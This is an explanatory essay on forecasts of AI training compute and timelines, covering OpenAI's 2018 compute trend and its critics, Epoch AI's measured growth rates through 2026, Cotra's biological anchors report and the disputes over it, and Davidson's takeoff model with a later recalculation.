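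In *AI and Compute*, published in January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, used Google's cloud prices to estimate what the largest training run would cost if OpenAI's trend continued. The cost would match that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023. It would pass the yearly cost of the Apollo programme, scaled to the modern economy, in October 2024, and US GDP in June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027, because training compute would grow much faster than prices fell.

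Lohn and Musser considered two limits besides money. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and even if there were ten times as many chips as estimated, this would happen only a year later. Large models also have to be split across many chips, which spend more and more time exchanging data. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already.

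Their own figures show that the trend had slowed. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. But GPT-3 used about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is a doubling every 4.8 months over almost eight years. Nearly all of that rise came before 2018, since GPT-3 used only twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier.

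### Extending the line to 2026

Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero is equivalent to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The table extends the 3.4-month doubling from that figure, starting in October 2017, and compares it with estimates for later models. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 model, are from a New York Times article by Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*.

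| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | FLOP on the 2018 line | Line too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10^26 | 300× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^28 | 4,000× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^31 | 50,000× |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | nearly 10^27 | 4 × 10^32 | 400,000× |

The 2018 trend line is 4.7 orders of magnitude too high for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million to train. At the same cost per unit of compute, a training run on the trend line would cost about $27 trillion, close to the annual output of the United States. When Brockman's five years ended in mid-2023, the line was already more than three orders of magnitude above the training compute of the largest models.

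The starting figure affects the result less than the growth rate does. A threefold error in the estimate for AlphaGo Zero changes the result by the same factor, and starting from AlexNet gives nearly the same answer, 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Lohn and Musser's version of the line is lower, at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP on the day of GPT-3's release, perhaps because a line fitted to all the systems falls below the largest ones. Extended to July 2025, it gives about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, which is still 1,000 times too high.

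The critics were right that the trend would end, but it did not end for the reason they calculated. AlphaGo Zero cost millions of dollars, not billions, and growth slowed long before any company reached Carey's $20 billion. Lohn and Musser thought that progress would have to rely much less on compute, yet the largest training runs grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Their estimate for GPT-4 was much closer. Assuming it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, they estimated that it would need at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than twice the estimate in the table.

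Garfinkel's argument also works in the other direction. Compute grew more slowly after 2017 than the trend implied, but AI systems still improved enormously. Each increase in compute, together with whatever else changed, therefore produced more progress than someone who believed the trend would have expected.

Carey had also estimated when the trend would pass the amount of compute that human-level AI might require. The median of several published estimates for the speed needed to simulate a brain is 10^18 FLOP/s. Running a computer at that speed for the 18 years of a childhood takes about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the trend had continued, developers would have trained a model with that much compute by about the start of 2022. Grok 4 nearly reached it in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra passed it in 2026, more than four years later than the trend implied. Carey made the estimate conditional on the AI having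 a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, and the published estimates of the brain's speed differ by a factor of more than 10^11.

### The measured record

Researchers have since collected far more data. In May 2024 Epoch AI measured several groups of models, and the growth rate depended on which group it chose:

| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models of all sizes | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1× |
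| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3× |
| Ten largest at any time | since 2018 | 4.2× |
| Notable language models | 2017 to 2024 | 9.5× |
| Ten largest language models | since mid-2020 | 5.0× |

Epoch AI summarised this as 4–5× a year. At 4× a year, a millionfold gap takes about four years longer to close than on OpenAI's trend.

Growth in training compute clearly slowed around 2018, but the cause is uncertain. Epoch AI suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could catch up quickly once they saw that larger runs gave better results. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to build. If so, OpenAI mistook a period of catching up for a lasting rate of growth, though Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

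AlphaGo Zero also distorts estimates of growth. It and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, used far more training compute than anything else at the time, most of it to play simulated games. AlphaGo Zero made the 2018 graph look steeper because it came near the end. Growth measured from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 looks slow, at only 2.8× a year, because the starting point is so high. Epoch AI left both programs out when it calculated the 4.2× in the table, and found 3.3× with them included.

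Language models show the opposite effect. By Bhatia's count, GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10^19 operations to train in 2018, so training compute in OpenAI's own series has grown more than 50-million-fold in eight years, or about 8.5× a year. That is close to the old trend, but GPT-1 used about 9,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero, so much of the growth was catching up with the largest systems.

Epoch AI also tested its rate of 4× a year by extrapolating from GPT-3. This predicts 1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, compared with estimates of 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. The test is weaker evidence than a real forecast, because Epoch AI chose the rate after seeing these models. With only the data available before GPT-3, it would have had to choose between roughly 3× and 7× a year.

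### How long a run can last

Developers cannot go on extending their runs, which supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, because chips and algorithms keep improving while a run is under way. Suppose a developer needs a model by a fixed date and must settle on its chips and methods on the day training starts. Starting early gives more months of training, and starting late gives better tools. If the tools improve by a factor G each year, a run of L years ending at time T yields effective compute in proportion to

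L × G^(T − L)

which is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln(G). With software improving 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×, G is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months, the same as the figure in Epoch AI's analysis. Anyone who trains for longer would have done better to wait.

The limit on the length of a training run depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved 2× a year, the best run would last about 12 months, and if they improved 6× a year, it would last less than 6 months. Epoch AI estimates a limit of 6 to 14 months and expects leading runs to reach it between August 2025 and September 2029, with May 2027 as the central date.

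If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else compensated, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips or by spreading a run across several data centres. They can also add new chips partway through a run, so they have less reason to wait for those chips before starting.

### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a flagship model that took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers train models. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, the later stage that shapes the model's behaviour. In about September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more post-training to teach models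 to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that this let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, that would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could manage while competitors were releasing better models. It would also have tied up scarce chips. In Transformer's late-2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 and also needed them for its users and experiments. Josh You also considered it unrealistic for a company to expand its computing capacity tenfold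 every year, as OpenAI's 2018 trend would have required.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute in total than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It is also unclear what the total should include. If a large model generates training data for a small one, the large model's compute arguably counts toward both.

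Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra did, using nearly 10^27 operations, about twice as many as Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts slightly above GPT-4.5. Astra came 14 months after Grok 4, so compute grew only about 1.8× a year between them. Two models are too few to establish a slowdown, particularly when growth from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra still averages about 3.6× a year.

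The hardware is consistent with a run of that size. According to 今泉 (2026), *AGI一歩手前のAstraは1,400本のラックスケールシステムGB200 NVL72でトレーニング*, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI used more than 100,000 Blackwell chips for Astra. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 older chips for GPT-4, so the number of chips rose at least fourfold while compute rose almost fiftyfold. Faster chips and longer or more efficient runs account for the rest of the increase. Huang added that 400,000 more chips would come next.

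Estimates of training compute are much rougher for recent models than they were in 2018, when researchers published enough detail for others to count the operations. Epoch AI has to infer the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Its speculative range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute grows 5× a year, that fourfold range equals about ten months of growth.

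## Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report

Moravec had estimated the computing speed needed to run a finished mind, and OpenAI had counted the operations used to train a single system. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined the two approaches in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She used the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative model", a single system whose copies would together amount to transformative AI, and then worked out when someone could afford that much. She pictured transformative AI bringing economic growth of about 30% a year instead of 3%.

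Cotra estimated the requirement assuming 2020 methods, including whatever a team could devise in two to five years. She counted later gains from better methods on the supply side of the calculation. She did not know which biological quantity was the right comparison, so she used six, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability.

### How much compute the anchors imply

Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65%. For these, she took the brain's speed as about 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's 1998 figure, and assumed that a system built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP/s. She then estimated the system's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Each parameter in an ordinary network accounts for one to a hundred operations every time the network runs, and a system working at human speed would run between once every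 ten seconds and ten times a second. This gave her about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of connections in the brain.

Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra estimated the relation from existing ones. The result is

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

where F is the system's speed, H the length of one training example in seconds, and P the number of parameters. With 3 × 10^14 parameters, the last two factors come to about 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or roughly two per parameter. If each example lasts a year, the total is

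10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

Cotra drew the inputs from wide ranges instead of fixing them, and her median for examples of about a year was 10^38.

Cotra called H the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience a system needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A second or so may be enough for predicting the next word of a text, while learning a profession could require months. She named H as her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible.

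Cotra's case for long horizons began with how slowly AI systems learned. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, played the equivalent of 400,000 years, while professionals need a few years of practice. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Researchers seemed unlikely to write such a learning method by hand, so training would have to produce it. Evolution had selected animals for this ability over generations that lasted months or years, and trainers might have to let each attempt run about as long before they could judge it.

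There were also reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a good step without waiting for the final outcome, and trainers can break long reasoning into short pieces. Skills that a system learns over minutes may also carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty. Cotra therefore made three anchors, with median horizons of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year.

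For the lifetime anchor, Cotra estimated that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s from birth to age 32 performs about 10^24 FLOP, then multiplied this by 1,000 because AI systems needed far more data than a person. GPT-3, for example, had processed about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. For the genome anchor, she kept the brain's speed and the long horizon but cut the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in human DNA. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10^21 animals, each with a nervous system roughly like a tiny worm's, were alive at any given time over a period of 10^16 seconds. At 10^4 FLOP/s each, they would have performed 10^41 FLOP.

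| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1,000 times a brain's activity up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in human DNA | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
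| Evolution | All animal brain activity since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP by ruling out requirements below 10^23 and discounting those up to 10^27. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million, and she reasoned that if so little compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one. She also doubted the genome anchor, because if it were right, a system that could learn a new video game in an hour would have cost only a few million dollars to train, and nobody had managed it.

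The three anchors that require the least compute have 35% of the weight and the medium-horizon anchor has 30%, so the median of the combined distribution falls near the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. That is about 11 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training used.

### When someone could afford it

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that Cotra spent most of her time on how much compute would be needed and much less on its supply. She assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this would double every 2.5 years, until chips were about a million times cheaper. Rose Hadshar later compared these inputs with other people's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and notes that Cotra considered the price forecast her least robust.

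Cotra guessed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this figure would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy. She based this ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She expected software progress to halve the computing requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and she capped the total gain for each anchor.

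A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP by 2025, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26, which is 7.9 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon anchor's requirement. Each year after that, higher spending closes 0.15 orders of the gap, cheaper chips close 0.12, and better software closes 0.15 by halving the requirement every two years. At that rate the gap would close in about 19 years, but spending reaches its ceiling shortly before then, which delays the crossing to about 2045.

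With all the anchors included, the model gave a probability of about 8% that the training run would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay, the probability reached 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded this to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Epoch AI notes that she thought the model's probabilities were too high for early years, because regulation or other obstacles could cause delays, and too low for later years, because researchers would by then have found other routes to transformative AI.

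In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She did so mainly because she now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. Previously she had imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. Automating AI research also seemed to need less slow, long-horizon training. She gave more weight to the possibility that enlarging language models to about the size of a brain would work, and allowed that growing investment might speed up research.

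She also corrected her estimate of the price of compute. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as her reference chip, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using chips more efficiently. Together, these corrections raised her 2020 figure for compute per dollar almost tenfold. None of them was based on a new measurement of software progress.

### What the data show

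Cotra's forecast of the largest training run has been very accurate. Her inputs imply 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest model released that year, used about 5 × 10^26. Her growth rates then give roughly 10^27 by September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and it used nearly that much. Epoch's estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but other forecasts missed by more. A later Epoch AI projection put the largest model of 2025 at about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, several times too low. Extrapolating OpenAI's 2018 trend would have given a figure 50,000 times too high.

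Two smaller errors partly cancelled out. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, half Cotra's guess, but each dollar bought about 10^18 FLOP, 2.5 times what she had assumed. Her 2022 correction to the price of compute was too large, implying 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025.

Scott Alexander's 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten draws on John Crox's comparison of the report's inputs with Epoch AI's later measurements. Alexander concludes that Cotra was close on spending and price-performance, left out the length of training runs, and went badly wrong on software progress, which she put at about 1.3× a year against a measured 3×. He gives the total growth in effective compute as 3.6× a year in the model and 10.7× in the data. Counting from 2020, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would close in about 2042 at the lower rate and 2032 at the higher one.

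But Cotra's median was later than 2042 because of the rates she assumed for the years after 2025. The table compares those rates with Epoch AI's measurements up to 2025.

| Driver | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4× | 1.9× |
| Price-performance | 1.3× | 1.35× |
| Length of training run | left out | 1.4× |
| Software progress | 1.3× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 2.4× | 10.7× |

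At 2.4× a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 31 years, which leads to 2051. Alexander's 3.6× may describe the faster growth that Cotra expected before 2025, or it may be a mistake, since he gives the same figure for the measured growth of physical compute alone.

The table overstates Cotra's error on spending so far. She expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and more slowly after that, and the slower rate has matched the largest runs until now. Leaving out run length has also done little harm yet, because total compute still came out about right. No other error offset the one on software. Six years of progress multiply effective compute by about 730 at 3× a year, but by less than 5 at 1.3×. The difference is about 2.2 orders of magnitude, or nearly six years of progress at the pace Cotra assumed after 2025.

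Cotra assumed that better methods could cut the medium-horizon requirement at most a thousandfold by 2100. If the measured rate of software improvement applies to that requirement, most of that gain had arrived by 2026.

### Where the software estimate came from

Cotra wrote that of the four main parts of the model, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. An older survey of other kinds of software suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

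She then lowered the rate to one halving every 2 to 3.5 years. Researchers had been able to work directly on image recognition, which has a clear score, but nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model, so gains would have to come indirectly. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that some readers would prefer to raise the rate instead.

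Cotra's adjustment accounted for about 30% of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, and the study accounted for the other 70%. If she had used the study's halving time of 16 months unchanged, her rate would have been about 1.7× a year, still far below 3×. Alexander explains the study's share by noting that measured progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2020 researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, while the most advanced language models had much more room to improve.

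Better evidence came later, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months. Cotra's slowest and fastest assumptions both fall outside their 90% range of 2 to 22 months, the fastest only narrowly. Her caution about transformative models remains untested, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a transformative model may not fall by the same factor.

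### Fixed rates and guessed requirements

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued in 2022 that Cotra's results were overconfident because she gave the computing requirement a wide distribution but used single values for the price and software trends. He also guessed that software would improve faster than she expected, though he had two more years of data.

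With Cotra's other rates for the years after 2025 unchanged, twelve orders of magnitude take until 2051 if software improves 1.3× a year, until 2044 at 1.7× (the image study's rate), and until 2036 at 3×. Treating the software rate as uncertain would have moved some probability to much earlier dates and shown how much the forecast depended on it. But the fastest rate in Cotra's evidence, one halving every 13 months, is only 1.9× a year and gives 2042, so a distribution that covered only that evidence would still have missed what happened.

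Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* distinguishes expecting a serious pandemic at some point from forecasting that one will start in November 2019. He thought the brain's computation could at best support the first kind of claim about AI, because it does not determine when researchers will find a method that works. In Alexander's summary, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920, and no steady rate of improvement captures that change. Yudkowsky also expected people to look for new methods if the existing ones were going to take until the 2050s, which was a reason to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. In an informal bet, he gave even odds on 2030.

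Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions the report did not make. Cotra had not claimed that developers would build transformative AI by training one enormous model with 2020 methods. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky stressed conclusions that need fewer assumptions. He expected the first models of roughly the brain's size within a decade or so, and thought that even the more extreme anchors would probably become affordable this century. On this view, the model gives a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI will take, since developers might find a cheaper method first.

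Yudkowsky's view of the date has so far held up better than his reason for it. Most forecasters now expect human-level AI well before 2050, but Alexander sees no change in AI as large as the invention of the aeroplane. He thinks the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, which use much more compute to work out each answer, are too small a change to affect Cotra's model.

Other critics replied to Alexander in 2026 that reasoning models were the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because they broke the link between better AI and larger training runs. This is partly true, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. But Epoch AI could still describe the gain as a tenfold saving in pretraining, equal to about two years of software progress at the measured rate. A sudden jump of that size fits a smooth curve badly, though it can still be measured in effective compute.

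The same critics argued that the requirement was a guess, and that correcting the software rate could not fix the method. Multiplying several rough guesses gives a usable answer if each is off by only a factor of two or so, because some of the errors cancel, but nobody could say how far off the anchors were. Averaging the anchors helps only if the reasoning behind them is sound, and the critics doubted the reasoning behind any method that counted the nervous systems of worms. Alexander had argued in his review that the extreme anchors offset each other, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the date. The critics answered that two absurd estimates can have a reasonable average, and that absurd extremes are a reason to distrust the estimates between them.

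The faster training compute grows, the less the choice of anchor affects the forecast. If the software gain since 2020 is about 730-fold, GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is past the lifetime anchor, and no AI has yet produced economic growth of 30% a year, which supports Cotra's decision to give that anchor little weight. The short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors are about 1, 4.6 and 8.1 orders of magnitude away. At 10.7× a year, training runs would reach them around 2028, 2031 and 2034. That is a range of six or seven years, compared with about 18 years at 2.4× a year, though spending and run length may not grow that fast for so long.

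Alexander thinks the evidence can narrow the range further. In METR's tests, AI has completed tasks that take people hours, so he rules out the short-horizon anchor and considers the long one unlikely. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples used to train it. Cotra had suggested that skills from short training might carry over to long tasks, so success on tasks lasting hours is compatible with the short-horizon anchor and may even support it.

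Alexander's claim that the corrected model would have looked prescient also depends on today's expectations, because the event it predicts has not happened yet. The critics are right that the compute requirement remains unconfirmed. The AI Futures Project has since stopped basing that requirement on the brain and uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute that an automated programmer needs.

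### Whether the model restates Moore's law

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the report, despite its elaborate detail, amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even a rerun of evolution eventually becomes affordable. Alexander found this objection puzzling, because every forecast has background assumptions and the model is still useful for turning them into a date.

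Cotra's ceilings on spending and software progress show that Nostalgebraist described the model accurately. If chips stopped getting cheaper in 2025 and the US economy grew 3% a year, 1% of US output in 2050 would be about $500 billion, enough to buy 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Software could cut the medium-horizon requirement to no less than 3 × 10^31 FLOP, so the largest affordable training run would be about 150 times too small. In the model, only cheaper chips could close that gap, and they did so around 2045.

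Cotra's model was even more sensitive to spending. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Hadshar put their median answers into the model. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about software, expecting the compute needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, although their question covered only image classification. But they expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4. These answers moved the model's median to about 2090, and the slower growth in spending made the largest difference. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, a figure developers had already passed by 2023.

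At the measured rates, the model depends much less on hardware prices. If price-performance stopped improving while spending, run length and software kept growing as they have, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 13 years to close instead of 12. Spending would still reach its ceiling eventually, but by then developers would have much less of the gap left to close.

The forecast therefore went wrong because it underestimated software progress, which also made it so dependent on hardware. Cotra expected software to add about 0.11 orders of magnitude a year, but it has added almost 0.5. Her low estimate meant that the model needed decades of cheaper chips and rising budgets to reach its requirement. Her forecast of what those chips and budgets would buy has held up for six years.

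## Davidson's 2023 takeoff model

Cotra had assumed that chips and software would improve at fixed rates, however much people spent on research and however capable AI became. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, replaced the fixed rates with a model of the economy. In his model, chips and software improve faster when people do more research, and AI that can do part of the research speeds up both. Epoch AI wrote the code. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduced a website where readers can change the inputs.

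Davidson took the compute requirement from Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report and raised it tenfold because he was forecasting AGI, which he considered harder to build than a transformative model. His median estimate was about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

### The gap between partial and full automation

Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He counted a task only if AI could "readily" do it, meaning that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made this a priority. The measure therefore includes tasks that AI could do but companies had not yet given it.

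Davidson called the difference in effective compute between these two levels the effective FLOP gap. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, so AI trained with 10^32 FLOP could do 20% of tasks. He thought anything from one to eight orders was possible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a gap of about five orders. The weak link between brain size and IQ in people suggests only one or two. But if the hardest tasks need training examples that last months, the gap is probably more than five.

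### Research that gets harder

To predict software and hardware, Davidson used a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in economics. Research produces progress, but each advance takes more research than the last because people find the easier ideas first. He fitted the model to past data and found that each doubling of all the software research ever done produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency:

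software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research)^1.25

Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 1.74 times as much research as the one before. For hardware, a doubling of cumulative research gives about five doublings of price-performance, so each one takes only about 15% more research than the last. Progress in both areas slows unless the research effort keeps growing.

Davidson expected investors to "wake up" when AI could do about 6% of tasks. After that, world spending on AI chips would double every three years, and research on chips would grow 17% a year instead of about 4%. Developers would also use a rapidly growing share of the world's chips for the largest training run. He based these rates partly on wartime production and past booms in the chip industry. He expected the effective compute of the largest run to grow by only about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by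 0.4 once developers could not raise their share of the chips. The measured rate is now about one order of magnitude a year. In a 2023 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reported that the model put the wake-up around 2034, which he already thought was far too late.

### Feedback from automation

If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research speeds up by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). It speeds up more if AI does much more work on its tasks than people did. But the tasks that still need people limit the speed-up, which under Davidson's best guess cannot exceed 1/(1 − x)^3.

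| Share of tasks automated | Smallest speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |

Developers could probably run many copies of an AI, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. Alexander repeats an example in which developers spend four months training an AGI with 10^32 FLOP. A tenth of those computers could then run about 100 million copies.

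At each time step, the program calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, which tasks AI can do. It then adds up the research that people and AI do, and raises software efficiency and price-performance accordingly for the next step. Economic growth from automation also adds to the money available for training.

With a gap of four orders of magnitude, going from 20% to full automation takes about 12 years in the program if only people do research, and about 5 years if AI helps. Davidson explained the speedup with a simpler calculation. If the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the share of the distance still to cover, the last 80% takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units of time instead of the 0.8 it would take at constant speed, which is 2.5 times as fast.

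### The original dates

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random. The median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model with almost the same compute requirements. The earliest tenth of runs reached full automation before 2030, and the latest tenth had not reached it by 2100. Automation was the main reason for the earlier date. In his best-guess scenario, it saved about six years, and faster growth in training spending saved another two.

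People who retell the forecast usually give 2040. Davidson's best-guess scenario gives 2044, but the date moved about five years earlier when he let developers make up for a smaller training run by using more computation when running the AI, which probably explains the difference. He cited an OpenAI experiment in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Reasoning models released from 2024 onwards also use more computation at run time in place of a larger training run.

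Davidson noted that most measurements showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming a doubling time of 2.5 years for AGI. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer.

### Disputes over the gap

If full automation always takes 10^36 FLOP, narrowing the gap makes AGI arrive later. AI then becomes useful only shortly before it can do everything, so it has less time to speed up research. Davidson explained this in the full text, *Takeoff speeds report*. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an invited reviewer advised him to point it out wherever it came up because it is so counter-intuitive.

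Another critic went through the code and found a side effect that is harder to defend. The program uses the gap between the compute requirements for 20% and full automation to calculate the requirements for smaller shares of tasks. If a forecaster raises the requirement for full automation to 10^39 FLOP but leaves the one for 20% at 10^32, the program cuts the requirement for 5% about twelvefold, and investors wake up to AI's potential about two and a half years earlier. Expecting the hardest tasks to need more compute should not lower the estimate for the easiest ones. Davidson replied that if tasks have similar requirements above 20%, they probably do below it too. That is a reason to expect some link, but the program imposes the same link on every forecast.

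The critic also objected to changing one input at a time, because whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate may also make AI a poor substitute for human researchers. Davidson had concluded that, for a given requirement, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. When the critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, strengthened the bottlenecks and removed the option of longer thinking, AGI came later. Davidson's random runs did link some inputs, so that fast growth in one kind of AI spending usually came with fast growth in the others, but the links he described as most important did not include one between the gap and the bottlenecks.

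The invited reviewer thought much of the evidence for the gap was irrelevant. The gap should measure the distance between the tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest, and the range of human skill at one game, such as Go, is weak evidence of that distance. The reviewer also thought Davidson should not have averaged evidence that gave only minimum values with the rest. The reviewer therefore suspected that the gap was wider than four orders of magnitude, but also thought that a new method could bring AGI within the decade. Trent Kannegieter gave Davidson five arguments for later dates, so the critics disagreed about whether the forecast was too early or too late.

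### Crox's recalculation

In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into the model. In Epoch AI's data, effective compute was growing about 12× a year, compared with about 2.5× in Davidson's version. Crox called the new pace five times faster, but measured in orders of magnitude per year it is 2.7 times faster (1.08 against 0.40). This change alone moved the model's forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

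Crox also replaced the compute requirement. METR had found that the best models of late 2024 did about as well on AI research tasks as people working for four hours. Partly on that evidence, Crox estimated that such models could automate 2.5% of AI research, with 1% to 10% plausible. Those models had used about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured relative to 2022 algorithms. In the takeoff model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more compute, and going from 2.5% takes a little over five. Full automation would therefore take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude less than Davidson had assumed. With the old growth rates, the new requirement gave a date of 2032.

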